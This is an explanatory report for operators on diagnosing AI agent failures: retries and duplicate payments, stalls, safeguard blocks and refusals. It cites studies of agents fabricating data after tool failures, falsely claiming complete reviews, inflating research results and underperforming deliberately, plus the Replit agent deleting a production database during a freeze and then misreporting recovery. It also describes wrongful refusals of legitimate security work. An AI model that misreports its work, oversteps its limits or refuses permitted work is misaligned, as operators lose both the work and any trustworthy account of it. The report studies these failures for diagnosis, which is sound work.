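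Timeouts were rare in the one set of production records that Yang and colleagues examined, which came from six developers at a single company. The harness stopped 81 of 52,953 shell commands (about 0.15%) at a time limit. The timeout rate for shell commands on a developer's machine is a poor guide to the rate for bank payments, though, so operators need to measure how often their own tools time out.

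### How a careful operator pays twice

Suppose an agent pays a supplier €4,000 through a bank's software interface, with a time limit of 30 seconds. The bank is busy and needs 45 seconds, so the harness reports a timeout. The operator checks the account, finds no payment and tells the agent to pay again. A few seconds later the first payment goes through, followed by the second.

The operator did check, but the account would have looked the same whether the payment was lost or late. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proved that checking alone can't remove the risk of a duplicate. Until a delayed request takes effect, every check gives the same result as if the request had been lost. An agent that is certain to finish the job after a lost request must eventually resend it, so it will also resend a request that is delayed long enough, creating a duplicate.

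Knowing the maximum delay solves the problem, because the agent can wait that long, allow for any lag in the records, and then check. According to Li, few services publish this limit.

According to *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a retry is justified when either the operator has proof that the first attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later, or the service guarantees that the repeat will not count as a new request. Services usually provide that guarantee through an idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result and doesn't act again. This makes the payment idempotent, meaning it has the same effect whether the agent carries it out once or several times.

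The table applies the rule to the payment. It shows how many payments the supplier ends up with if the operator's check finds nothing.

| Response | First attempt never ran | First attempt still running | First attempt finished but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do nothing more | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### How agents handle the same choice

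Agents often make this decision before an operator sees anything. Li used simulated services to test nine recent models on tasks such as billing customers, sending email and deploying software. Li injected faults and counted the actions that took effect, regardless of what the agents reported.

When an action had taken effect and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked first. The two weaker models in the main comparison repeated it in 18%. But when the original request was still on its way, the six strongest models repeated the action in 56% of episodes. All these episodes included an injected fault, so the rates don't show how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use.

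All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending the request still created a duplicate, because they hadn't waited long enough. Nearly all were using services whose records lag, and they counted the lag from the error message instead of from when the request was carried out. Suppose an email goes out 90 seconds after the request and the sent folder lags by two minutes. The email becomes visible after 210 seconds, but an agent that gets an error at 30 seconds and waits two minutes will check at 150 seconds.

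A misleading check can be worse than no check. With this and similar faults, the strongest models created duplicates in 13% of episodes when the service offered no way to look up past actions, compared with 28% to 31% when the actions were repeatable and could be looked up. Without a lookup, the models usually asked the operator, and Li's simulated operator always knew what had happened. A real operator would often see the same empty list as the agent.

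Instructing agents to perform every action exactly once helps a little. Each task ended with this instruction, and when Li removed it, duplicates of delayed requests rose from 58% to 71%. Agents rarely noticed the duplicates they created. They reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with duplicates, so an operator reading the report would have had no reason to look for a second payment.

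### What keys, checks and progress signals leave unresolved

Li also compared idempotency keys with waiting policies, which held back any repeated request for a set time and then checked whether the first had worked. In one test, every delayed request took effect after 90 seconds. In another, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours.

| Policy | Done exactly once, 90-second delay | Done exactly once, variable delay | Average time with variable delay |
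|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | – | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Every action accepts a key | 91% | 92% | 0.9 min |

Waiting before retrying works better than using idempotency keys if the delay has a short, known limit. Otherwise, keys are safer and much faster. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining failures with keys occurred when agents sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry.

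An agent can also choose the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key and an invalid one. When the invalid key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", the model used the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions. When it was labelled "Alternative key string", the model used the correct key in 39 of 40. Two related models, Sol and Terra, were right every time. The experiment covers only four tasks and a few phrasings, but it is a reason to let the harness manage keys. The harness can derive the key from the invoice number, so a restarted run uses the same one. If each new run creates its own key, an operator who restarts the agent unknowingly removes the protection.

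Services also discard keys after a while, so a key protects a retry only if the service keeps it for longer than the gap between the two attempts. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) describes a payment program that crashes and, once someone restarts it, repeats its recent work. The keys are correct, but the payment provider has already discarded them, so it charges some customers twice.

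The service may also store the key separately from the action. In tests for *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), a system that logs decisions about agents' tool calls once saved a record just before its database crashed, then returned an error. Judging by the system's code, a retry with the same key would have created a second record, because any error released the key for reuse.

A status check before a retry can find an action that has already taken effect, but it can't rule out one that is still pending. Sometimes even the service can't determine the outcome. *FinalityBench* (2026) contains 45 pairs of payment cases. Within each pair, all the records look alike and the official status checks return "unknown", but one payment will later settle and the other will fail permanently. The best first step may be to wait in both cases.

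Promising the model a check can also do harm. Li tested a harness that told the model the harness would check before any identical retry. With this promise, one strong model, GPT-6 Sol, asked the operator for help after delayed requests in 3% of episodes, down from 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

A heartbeat shows that a program is running and can send messages, but not that it is making progress. A missing heartbeat may only mean that the network dropped the message.

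The model often writes an agent's progress reports, and it can misreport how far the task has got. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026), customer-service agents ended each message with a tag for the current stage of the task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right tag at more than 90% of checkpoints before they had changed anything, but at only 6% to 12% once work was under way. Among the five models that did worst once work was under way, most wrong tags placed the agent before its first action. An operator who believes such a tag may restart the run, thinking that nothing has happened yet.

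GPT-6 Astra had the opposite weakness. After Wang and colleagues removed some stray formatting, its tags were correct at every mid-task checkpoint but at only 48% of checkpoints after the task was complete. The wrong tags all named an earlier stage, so an operator might keep waiting for work that was already done. Records of what the tools changed are better evidence of progress, although they can lag too.

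### Retries at every layer

Several layers of software may retry independently after a timeout. Suppose the program that contacts the bank makes up to three attempts, the harness runs that program up to three times, and the agent calls the tool up to three times. The bank can receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests for one payment, while the agent's record shows only three calls. With a 30-second limit on each attempt, the full sequence takes 13.5 minutes. If every attempt reaches the bank and only the replies are lost, the supplier could receive 27 payments.

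The lowest layer, below the model, hides duplicates more than any other. In Li's tests, automatic retries there cut the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%, because they had already resent the request before the model saw an error.

Time limits in different layers can also conflict. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a system for testing agents, allows 120 seconds for each model call and up to five retries, but only 300 seconds for the whole task. Two timed-out calls take at least 240 seconds, so the task ends during the third attempt. The agent's container then stops, and the test records a score of zero. Someone reading the scores could mistake a provider outage for a weak agent.

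Retries can also keep an outage going. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term *metastable failures* for overloads that continue after their trigger has gone. These failures need a system already close to its limit, a trigger that pushes it over, and a feedback loop that keeps it overloaded.

*Lecture 7 Dealing with Metastability*, from a university course, gives the example of a service that can handle 11,000 requests a second and normally receives 10,000. A spike adds 3,000 a second for three seconds. If the service slows so much that most requests time out, and clients try each one three times, the normal 10,000 requests become up to 30,000 attempts a second. The service can then stay overloaded long after the spike ends. An operator who looks for the cause then will find normal demand and no broken component.

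*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 21 metastable failures in public incident reports, including four each at Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Retries sustained more than half of the 21. The sample is small, and the researchers relied on judgement where a report gave few details.

They also describe an incident at Twitter, using internal data. During a load test, requests to a core service began to fail. Operators cut the load to more than 20% below its pre-peak level, but the success rate kept falling. Waiting jobs had filled the memory, so the software spent more time clearing it, which slowed the jobs and lengthened the queue. The service recovered only after operators restarted it.

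When similar incidents happened again, some engineers noticed that supporting services were slow and sped them up. Others changed memory settings or added servers. Each fix made the service more robust but addressed only one part of the loop.

The same thing could happen to someone running a hundred agents through one overloaded provider. If all hundred stall, restarting them adds to the overload, especially because each new request may include a long conversation. Pausing most agents and leaving longer gaps between retries is safer.

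### Faults that health checks miss

Before restarting anything, an operator may look at a status page or run a health check. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes faults in Microsoft's Azure cloud that harmed users while the monitoring system reported no problem. In one case, a customer's virtual machine lost its network connection, and the customer couldn't log in. A monitoring program inside the machine could still report through the host computer that all was well, so the control system did nothing.

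In another case, a storage server was running out of free space, but its management system still counted it as healthy and kept sending it data. The server crashed, and restarting it cleared the symptom that the management system could detect, so it looked healthy again. After this happened several times, the management system removed the server and copied its data elsewhere, which spread the problem to other servers.

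Gray failures are especially likely to affect agents because one run makes many calls. If a fault randomly affects a share p of calls, the chance that it affects at least one of n calls is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.5%, a health check that makes one call will pass 99.5% of the time, but the fault will affect about 63% of runs with 200 calls. An operator who sees most runs fail while the tool passes nearly every check may wrongly blame the model.

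### Stalls and loops in agents

A reasoning model can work for minutes without showing any text. Anthropic changed its default reasoning effort after long thinking made its interface seem frozen. A running token count would help an operator tell thinking from a dead connection, but the count also rises when the model is repeating its reasoning without making progress.

A looping agent can look healthy because its log keeps growing and each tool call succeeds. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, classifies "a loop of valid but useless actions" as a reasoning fault and lists time limits and step limits separately. One run can involve both if the agent loops until it reaches a limit. An operator who reads only the last line of the log will see the limit and may raise it, which gives the agent more time to loop.

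Repetition doesn't prove that an agent is stuck. Of the 81 production timeouts that Yang and colleagues examined, 27 came from loops that the agent had written to wait for a build or another unfinished job. The agents also ran 2,910 commands to check whether a process was still running. The operator needs to know whether the job the agent is waiting for is making progress.

Sometimes the job an agent is waiting for has already ended. In one test, a helper agent in Claude Code started a background process, and the harness ended the process when the helper finished. An agent still waiting for the process's output could wait forever.

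Other stalls happen when a command waits for input that nobody provides. Yang and colleagues found 1,345 such commands in public records of agent runs. In 339 of them, a program was asking for permission to download a package manager. When they ran 125 commands of this kind at a terminal where nobody typed, 123 hung. Harnesses can prevent the wait by closing the command's input, but 18 of 156 commands then reported success without doing what the agent had asked.

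An approval prompt can cause the same stall in the harness itself. If the prompt appears in a window nobody is watching, the run looks frozen. Restarting may not help, because the new run can stop at the same prompt.

On their own machine, operators can often answer the question by checking the operating system, which tracks what each program is waiting for. Yang and colleagues built a tool that uses this information to report a wait for input when a program has been blocked on its input for one second, has printed nothing and has used almost no processor time. In their tests, it caught 85% of such waits and raised no false alarms. The tool does not cover programs waiting for a reply from another server. The operating system can show that such a program is waiting, but not whether the reply will come.

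## Refusals, safeguard blocks, denied permissions and bugs

An agent can reply on time without completing the task. When it answers "I can't do that", a retry can work if the cause is a brief tool fault, but is unlikely to help if the cause is a refusal, a safeguard block or a missing permission.

### What reaches the operator

Models usually refuse in ordinary text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists these refusals as standard text responses, so a harness that counts every text reply as a finished turn will record them as successes.

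A block by one of Anthropic's classifiers arrives with the stop reason "refusal" and a field for the policy area, which can be "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" (help with developing competing AI models), "reasoning_extraction" (asking the model to reproduce its internal reasoning) or "general_harms". Anthropic warns that this field can also be empty, so a harness that checks only for a policy area will miss some blocks. An empty field also doesn't prove that the model itself declined. Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent here, because its billing guide for Claude Fable 5 says the model's own refusals also arrive with the stop reason "refusal".

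Some interfaces make a block look like normal completion. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle, sometimes with the stop reason "end_turn", which also marks a finished answer. When a developer submits requests as a batch, a refused request returns the result "succeeded". Harnesses can also rename the fields. For example, testing software maintained by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) records Anthropic's "refusal" as "content_filter".

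OpenAI's interface can instead return an error with the code cyber_policy, which some customers may receive partway through a streamed response, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. OpenAI can suspend a whole organization's access to a model after enough suspicious traffic, unless the organization labels its requests by individual user. One person's work can therefore stop a colleague's agent, and the colleague will find nothing in their own requests to explain it.

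In Codex, a safeguard may first appear as a delay. OpenAI shows a notice that the request needs additional safety checks, followed by either the answer or "This content can't be shown". If its systems flag many of an account's requests as risky, the checks can run on everything the account sends to certain models, whatever the subject. The checks also delay requests from other software, so an operator whose harness doesn't show the notice may conclude that the provider is overloaded.

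A tool's permission error normally goes to the agent first, and the agent may not pass it on. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents that searched for answers to unanswerable questions. With an ordinary search tool, every agent made up answers to a large share of them. When the tool refused instead, three agents (two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5) declined to answer 83.7% of the time, up from 24.4%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined to answer only 3.2% of the time, up from 1.4%. These refusals concerned missing information rather than missing access, so agents may handle a permission error differently, but a confident answer is still poor evidence that every tool worked.

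A block can also leave a task half done. Anthropic tells developers to discard any text that arrived before a block, but discarding the text doesn't undo file changes from earlier steps. A developer can set a second model to take over after a block, but that setting doesn't apply to model calls made inside a tool, such as those a helper agent makes. The main agent may then finish its part while the helper's part is missing.

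| What stopped the request | What arrives | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Ordinary text | Usually only the wording |
| An Anthropic classifier | A successful response, often blank | The stop reason "refusal", in most cases |
| An OpenAI safeguard | An error, a delay or a notice | The code cyber_policy, or the notice |
| A safeguard that switches models | A normal answer | The model name in the response |
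| A check for invalid input | An error with the code 400 | The error code |
| A tool or file permission | An error sent to the agent | The tool-call record |

### Safeguards that switch or weaken the model

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 with monitors that could send suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. On 12 February, a developer wrote in *Ask HN* (2026) that Codex had suddenly become much slower that afternoon and felt very different. The developer turned on detailed logs and found GPT-5.2 listed as the model. In a forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a member quoted what appears to be an OpenAI notice about plans to tell users when it was rerouting them. The log and the quoted notice make it very likely that the rerouting began before the notifications, although neither shows how many people it affected. In April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan,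 2026) reported that Codex displayed a notice and that the response logs named the model.

OpenAI had tested similar routing in ChatGPT. The company's head of ChatGPT wrote in September 2025 that the system might switch models during sensitive conversations, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active when asked (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Users who noticed only a change in tone would have needed to know that they could ask.

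When Anthropic's apps switch models, they tell the user and label each answer with the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the conversation then stays on the less capable model until the user changes it back. Software that calls Claude directly switches automatically only if a developer turns that feature on. With Anthropic's server-side version, the response marks the point where one model takes over from another. But for about an hour afterwards, requests in that conversation can go straight to the second model without the marker. An operator who wants to know which model did the work has to check the model name on every response.

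Even the model name would not have revealed one hidden safeguard, which Anthropic included in Claude Fable 5 on its release on 9 June 2026 for requests about frontier AI development. The original system card, a document on the model's abilities and safety, listed possible methods such as altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal computations. It also specified that Fable 5 would not hand these requests to another model, according to the passage preserved by Willison (2026). *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that users could therefore receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. After researchers and developers objected, Anthropic apologized and promised a visible switch to Opus 4.8. In an 11 June changelog entry in its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that an earlier version described the initial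 safeguards.

### Refusals mistaken for bugs

Users can mistake an access restriction for a fault. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a user who had spent three days trying to reach the new model suspected an error and asked for a fix. Another forum member, who wasn't from OpenAI, replied that the company now required identity verification. If that was the cause, retrying would not have helped. But verification may not have been the whole explanation, because someone then pointed out that the model was available in Codex's command-line version.

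Blocks are especially confusing when the operator's instruction is harmless. The classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. An agent doing routine maintenance might open an old security report and trigger a block. The operator would find nothing wrong with the instruction and might reasonably suspect a software bug.

After a block, the session can seem permanently broken because the content that triggered it stays in the conversation and the harness sends it again with every request. Anthropic warns that the refusals will continue until the developer removes or rephrases the turn that caused them, or clears the history. Restarting from a saved conversation can bring the problem back.

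Each refused retry also counts toward Anthropic's rate limits, and in three policy areas the company charges for it even if the model produced nothing. OpenAI's account-wide checks are temporary, but new activity that looks risky can extend them, so an operator who keeps resending a flagged request may prolong the slowdown. Giving the agent wider permissions doesn't affect a provider's classifier, and the agent keeps the extra access after the block ends.

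### Bugs mistaken for refusals

Some of the Codex restrictions of early 2026 may have resulted from a bug. In a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter, a commenter wrote that a software fault had led OpenAI to wrongly flag some users for cyber abuse, that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it, and that most people did not need to do anything. The commenter gave no official source. If the account is right, wrongly flagged users who reworded their prompts or verified their identity were trying to satisfy a policy that didn't apply to them. The developer in *Ask HN* was moved to GPT-5.2 again after verifying, which could be explained by a bug or by a classifier that was still flagging the work.

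Anthropic documents a clearer example. Suppose a classifier blocks 200 requests an hour, and a second model normally answers all of them. If that model becomes overloaded and can answer only half, the API returns the original refusal for the other 100. The operator sees refusals rise from zero to 100 an hour, even though the requests and the classifier haven't changed. Rewording the requests wouldn't fix the cause, which is the second model's lack of capacity. One clue is the recommended_model field, which can contain the name of a model to try directly when the API has skipped the second attempt.

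A real block can also come from a mistake in the harness. For example, a developer might add a "reasoning" field to a tool to make the agent's decisions easier to follow. This can trigger a "reasoning_extraction" block, because the field requires the model to write out its internal reasoning. Rewording the task won't help, since the cause is in the tool's description. Anthropic advises asking for a short explanation or a summary of the actions instead.

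Badly formatted tool results can cause blank answers, which are also easy to mistake for refusals because, as Anthropic notes, sending the empty reply back won't help. However, the stop reason for such a blank answer is "end_turn".

Some error messages are consistent with either a policy change or a bug. On 10 March 2026, Codex users on free and paid plans reported losing access to two models that had worked the day before. The error message they quoted in *Temporary issue or best available model has been actually downgraded* (2026) listed each model as "not supported" with a ChatGPT account. Users could not tell from this wording whether OpenAI had changed its policy or made a configuration mistake.

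### The Hugging Face responders

In 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's responders wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), they tried commercial models first, but the analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

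The responders then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. They ran it on their own infrastructure, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials in-house. With AI agents doing the analysis, they finished in hours what they would normally expect to take days.

The disclosure did not name the commercial models. Fortune (2026) later cited a new report from Hugging Face that identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and described them as having "refused a large part of that work". The original disclosure gave a slightly different impression, that the first attempt had failed entirely. Neither account gives the number of blocked requests or separates the models' own refusals from classifier blocks.

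The responders diagnosed the problem correctly, and changing models was an appropriate response. If they had mistaken the blocks for an outage, they could have lost hours retrying without knowing which credentials the attacker had taken. Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It says it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. A smaller organization may lack the hardware to follow this advice, and a model outside a provider's safeguards needs its own controls.

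### Measuring wrongful refusals

Measuring wrongful refusals requires requests that are known to be legitimate. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) took 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The contest was authorized, so the purpose of each prompt was known in advance. The models systematically refused legitimate requests that contained security-sensitive terms. Hugging Face had the same difficulty, since attackers and defenders write about the same tools and commands.

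Agents need a different kind of test because whether an action is acceptable often depends on its circumstances. *AgentBoundary* (2026) builds groups of four matched tasks that share the same tools and workflow. One task looks risky but includes facts that make it acceptable, such as permission or the use of made-up data. Another is plainly harmless. For example, an agent might have to delete customer records clearly marked as test data in the first task and old newsletters in the second. If it deletes the newsletters but refuses to delete the test records, it can use the tool, so inability is an unlikely explanation for the refusal.

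*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tested security agents, counted a reply as a refusal if it contained no tool call and matched a list of apology, inability or policy phrases. It also counted blocks by the provider's content filter. This method is easy to apply, but "I'm unable to connect" could match the list when the real problem is a broken connection. The harness ended an attempt at the first refusal it detected, so a false match could also stop an agent that might have recovered.

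Refusals were counted as failures in the main success rate. Suppose an agent makes 120 attempts, solves 48 and refuses 12. Its success rate is 40%, but it solved 44% of the attempts it did not refuse. A reader who sees only the 40% will slightly underestimate the agent's ability, and the gap grows quickly if refusals are common.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026) uses an AI judge for cases that fixed authorization checks can't settle. The judge labels a run as an over-refusal, a justified refusal or no refusal. It has no separate label for an agent that stopped because a tool failed, so someone using these labels to diagnose faults would need to add one.

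Results from ordinary chat may not apply to agents. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models refused harmful requests less often when they had access to tools, and less often still when they had to act through them. This pattern may not hold for wrongful refusals.

As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output only in areas where it measures few false positives: biology, frontier AI development and reasoning extraction. The omission of the "cyber" and "general_harms" categories suggests that wrongful blocks are more common there, though the billing rules include no false-positive rates.

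### Unable, unwilling or not trying

Inability, refusal and deliberate underperformance can all produce the same poor result. An agent that lacks a skill may apologize as if it were refusing, and an agent that won't do a task may claim that it can't. In deliberate underperformance, the model accepts the task but does worse than it could. This may come from the model itself or, as with Fable 5, from a provider's hidden safeguard.

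The simplest test is to give the agent a harmless task that uses the same tools and steps. The operator should keep the same model, settings and permissions, because changing several things at once makes the result hard to interpret.

| Harmless matched task | Original task | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails in the same way | Broken tool, missing permission or inability |
| Succeeds | The agent openly declines | Refusal or safeguard block |
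| Succeeds | The agent tries but does poorly | A harder task, a hidden limit or deliberate underperformance |

Confirming each pattern takes several runs, since an agent can fail once by chance. When the harmless task fails too, the operator can run the tool without the agent. If the tool fails on its own, the agent's ability isn't the immediate problem.

The mere presence of an unnecessary tool can change a model's answers. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) studies this effect by comparing answers to the same question with and without the tool. The no-tool condition shows whether the model could have answered on its own. An operator can run the same comparison using a question that doesn't need outside data. If the agent answers correctly once the tool is removed, a claim that it lacked the ability was wrong.

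Deliberate underperformance is the hardest to establish, because the original task may just be more difficult. A score far below chance is one of the few strong clues. Someone guessing at random on 20 questions with four choices each would get all of them wrong only about 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰), so a model that does so probably knows many of the answers. But a scoring program that misreads the answers could also produce a zero, and the operator should check for that first. This test would also miss a model that underperforms on purpose but still scores at or above chance.

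### How much a refusal message should reveal

The argument for vague messages is that detailed ones help people who want to misuse a model, since someone who knows exactly which rule stopped a request can look for its limits. Anthropic used a version of this argument to explain Fable 5's hidden safeguard. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement that people can probe visible safeguards, so these must be robust and take time to build. The company said a hidden safeguard could be narrower and would affect fewer legitimate users by mistake, but it concluded that it had made the wrong tradeoff.

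That reasoning has some merit, because even a bare "blocked" gives an abuser something to test against. But it's enough for an operator to know that a safeguard acted, which system it belongs to, whether a retry could help and where to report a mistake, and this information reveals little about the rule. Anthropic's broad policy areas meet most of this need without showing what in the request triggered the classifier. OpenAI's "This content can't be shown" is vaguer, but it at least identifies a block, and the company's support staff ask for the exact message and the request ID.

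Hiding the block altogether is much harder to justify. Anthropic estimated that the Fable 5 safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If that share were spread evenly, a run of 200 requests would have about a 6% chance of including at least one weakened answer. In practice, the safeguard would have mostly affected people building AI systems. Most operators would never have encountered it, but a few could have spent days looking for faults in their own code.

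## Failures reported as success, and the agent's own explanations

A silent failure produces no error, and the agent may report it as success, so the operator has no symptom to diagnose. When an agent refuses a task, by contrast, the operator at least knows that the work isn't done. When the operator does discover a silent failure, the first explanation available is often the agent's own.

### How a failed job becomes a success report

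Suppose an online shop asks an agent for a monthly report on sales and refunds. Someone has moved the refund records to a new server, so the agent's request to the old one fails. The harness catches the error so that one failed call doesn't end the run, then gives the agent an empty list with the status "ok". The agent can't tell that anything went wrong, because a month without refunds would produce the same reply.

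The agent fills the gap with an estimate based on last month's refunds. It then runs the shop's test, which checks only that the file opens and that every total is a number, so an invented figure passes. The agent may call the figure an estimate in its working notes, but in its short final summary it tells the operator that the report is complete.

An experiment suggests that much of the harm comes from losing the error status. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could get only from a tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and made every tool reply unusable. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either presented a value that the reply didn't support or gave a false reason for not providing the requested fact. The rate depended heavily on what the tool returned.

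| Tool reply | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |
| Value corrupted | ok | 23.3% |
| Value out of date or unavailable | ok | 18.6% |
| Needed field missing | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 0% |
| Timeout | error | 0% |

These rates include answers that repeated the unusable text, such as a balance of "#Zx!!". Most operators would notice these answers, so the rate of believable false answers must be lower.

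Agents also invent substitutes when they can see the failure. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that they couldn't complete as asked. When the file-reading tools were broken, the agents failed to report the problem in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the task was to download a document that didn't exist, in 45% of cases they saved a made-up file with no hint that it was synthetic. In one run, the agent gave a specific dose for a drug after the log showed "Dose found: None".

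Failures went unreported partly because many tasks required a multiple-choice answer or a fixed data format, which left no obvious place to mention them. When Guo and colleagues dropped that requirement for three of the models, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. In a separate test, they told the same models not to guess and to report problems. That also helped, but the models still did not report the problem in 25–50% of cases.

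### How often agents overstate their work

Even when nothing is broken, agents also overstate what they did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models on five file-review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security problems. All the files fitted into each model's context window. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line found only in that file, yet agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

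The agent falsely claimed to have covered everything in 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%. It made 409 false claims of a complete review and completed 366 reviews, so even if it also claimed completeness for all 366, only 47% of its claims would have been true.

The false claims hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), but their users knew the review was incomplete.

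An operator who looks only for false statements will miss many misleading reports. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in 10% of its incomplete reviews, but did not mention the gap in 66%. Requiring agents to use helper agents improved coverage for most of the six models tested this way, but between 83% and 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading.

These rates come from demanding tasks. The researchers used large, nested sets of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. Ordinary work may produce fewer false reports.

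How reliable a success report is also depends on the setting. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight model families. Agents falsely claimed success in about 45% of failed airline runs, a similar share of failed retail runs, and 3% of failed telecom runs.

| Setting | Runs that succeeded | Highest possible share of success claims that are true |
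|---|---|---|
| Airline | 78% | 89% |
| Telecom | 89% | 99.6% |

The last column uses Advani's counts and assumes that every successful run ended with a success claim and that no unclear final message was one. In the airline runs, a success claim therefore raises the operator's confidence by at most 11 percentage points. The telecom simulation let the customer check the result independently, which may have discouraged false claims, but it differed from the other two simulations in other ways.

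*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in real work. The study analysed 20,574 coding-agent sessions from public records and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even as the overall rate of such episodes fell. The study could count only what developers noticed and challenged, so it leaves out false reports that developers believed.

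A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 evaluation by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's achieved no improvement.

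Both models nevertheless reported inflated results. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. For example, if a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points too high. The transcripts show that both models recognized this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made the methods look more original than they were.

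### The Replit rollback

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent on Replit, an online programming platform. He had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the production database, which held the application's live data.

Lemkin described what followed in posts on X, which LatestLY reproduced. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, was impossible. He later wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

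The deletion and the false explanation were separate failures. The deletion was possible because an agent doing development work could change live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called that unacceptable. According to Fortune (2025), the company responded by separating development and production databases, improving its rollback system and adding a planning-only mode. The separation and the planning mode make another deletion less likely, but they don't stop an agent from giving wrong advice about recovery.

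Lemkin knew what had happened to the database but was mistaken about how serious the damage was. Someone who accepted the agent's answer might have started rebuilding the data by hand. If they later discovered that they could roll back the database, they would have had to choose between the original data and the rebuilt work, because a Replit rollback discards everything done after the saved state.

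The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's quick-start guide, a rollback also reverses database changes. The guide referred to the "development environment", so it was unclear whether this included the live database. Still, the guide was reason enough to doubt the agent and to try a rollback or ask Replit before giving up.

According to Fortune, Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. His posts don't show which. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeated the false explanation as fact, saying Lemkin had no way to roll back the changes, although it also reported that Masad said the company had backups.

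### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

An agent's explanation is generated text, so it can be plausible without describing what caused the failure. When Lemkin pressed Replit's agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" and "ran database commands without permission", according to Tom's Hardware. A log can confirm that the agent ran the commands. Panic is a common excuse in human apologies, so a model trained on human writing is likely to use the word whether or not it describes anything that happened. Lemkin also asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Such a score is also generated text, not a measurement of the damage.

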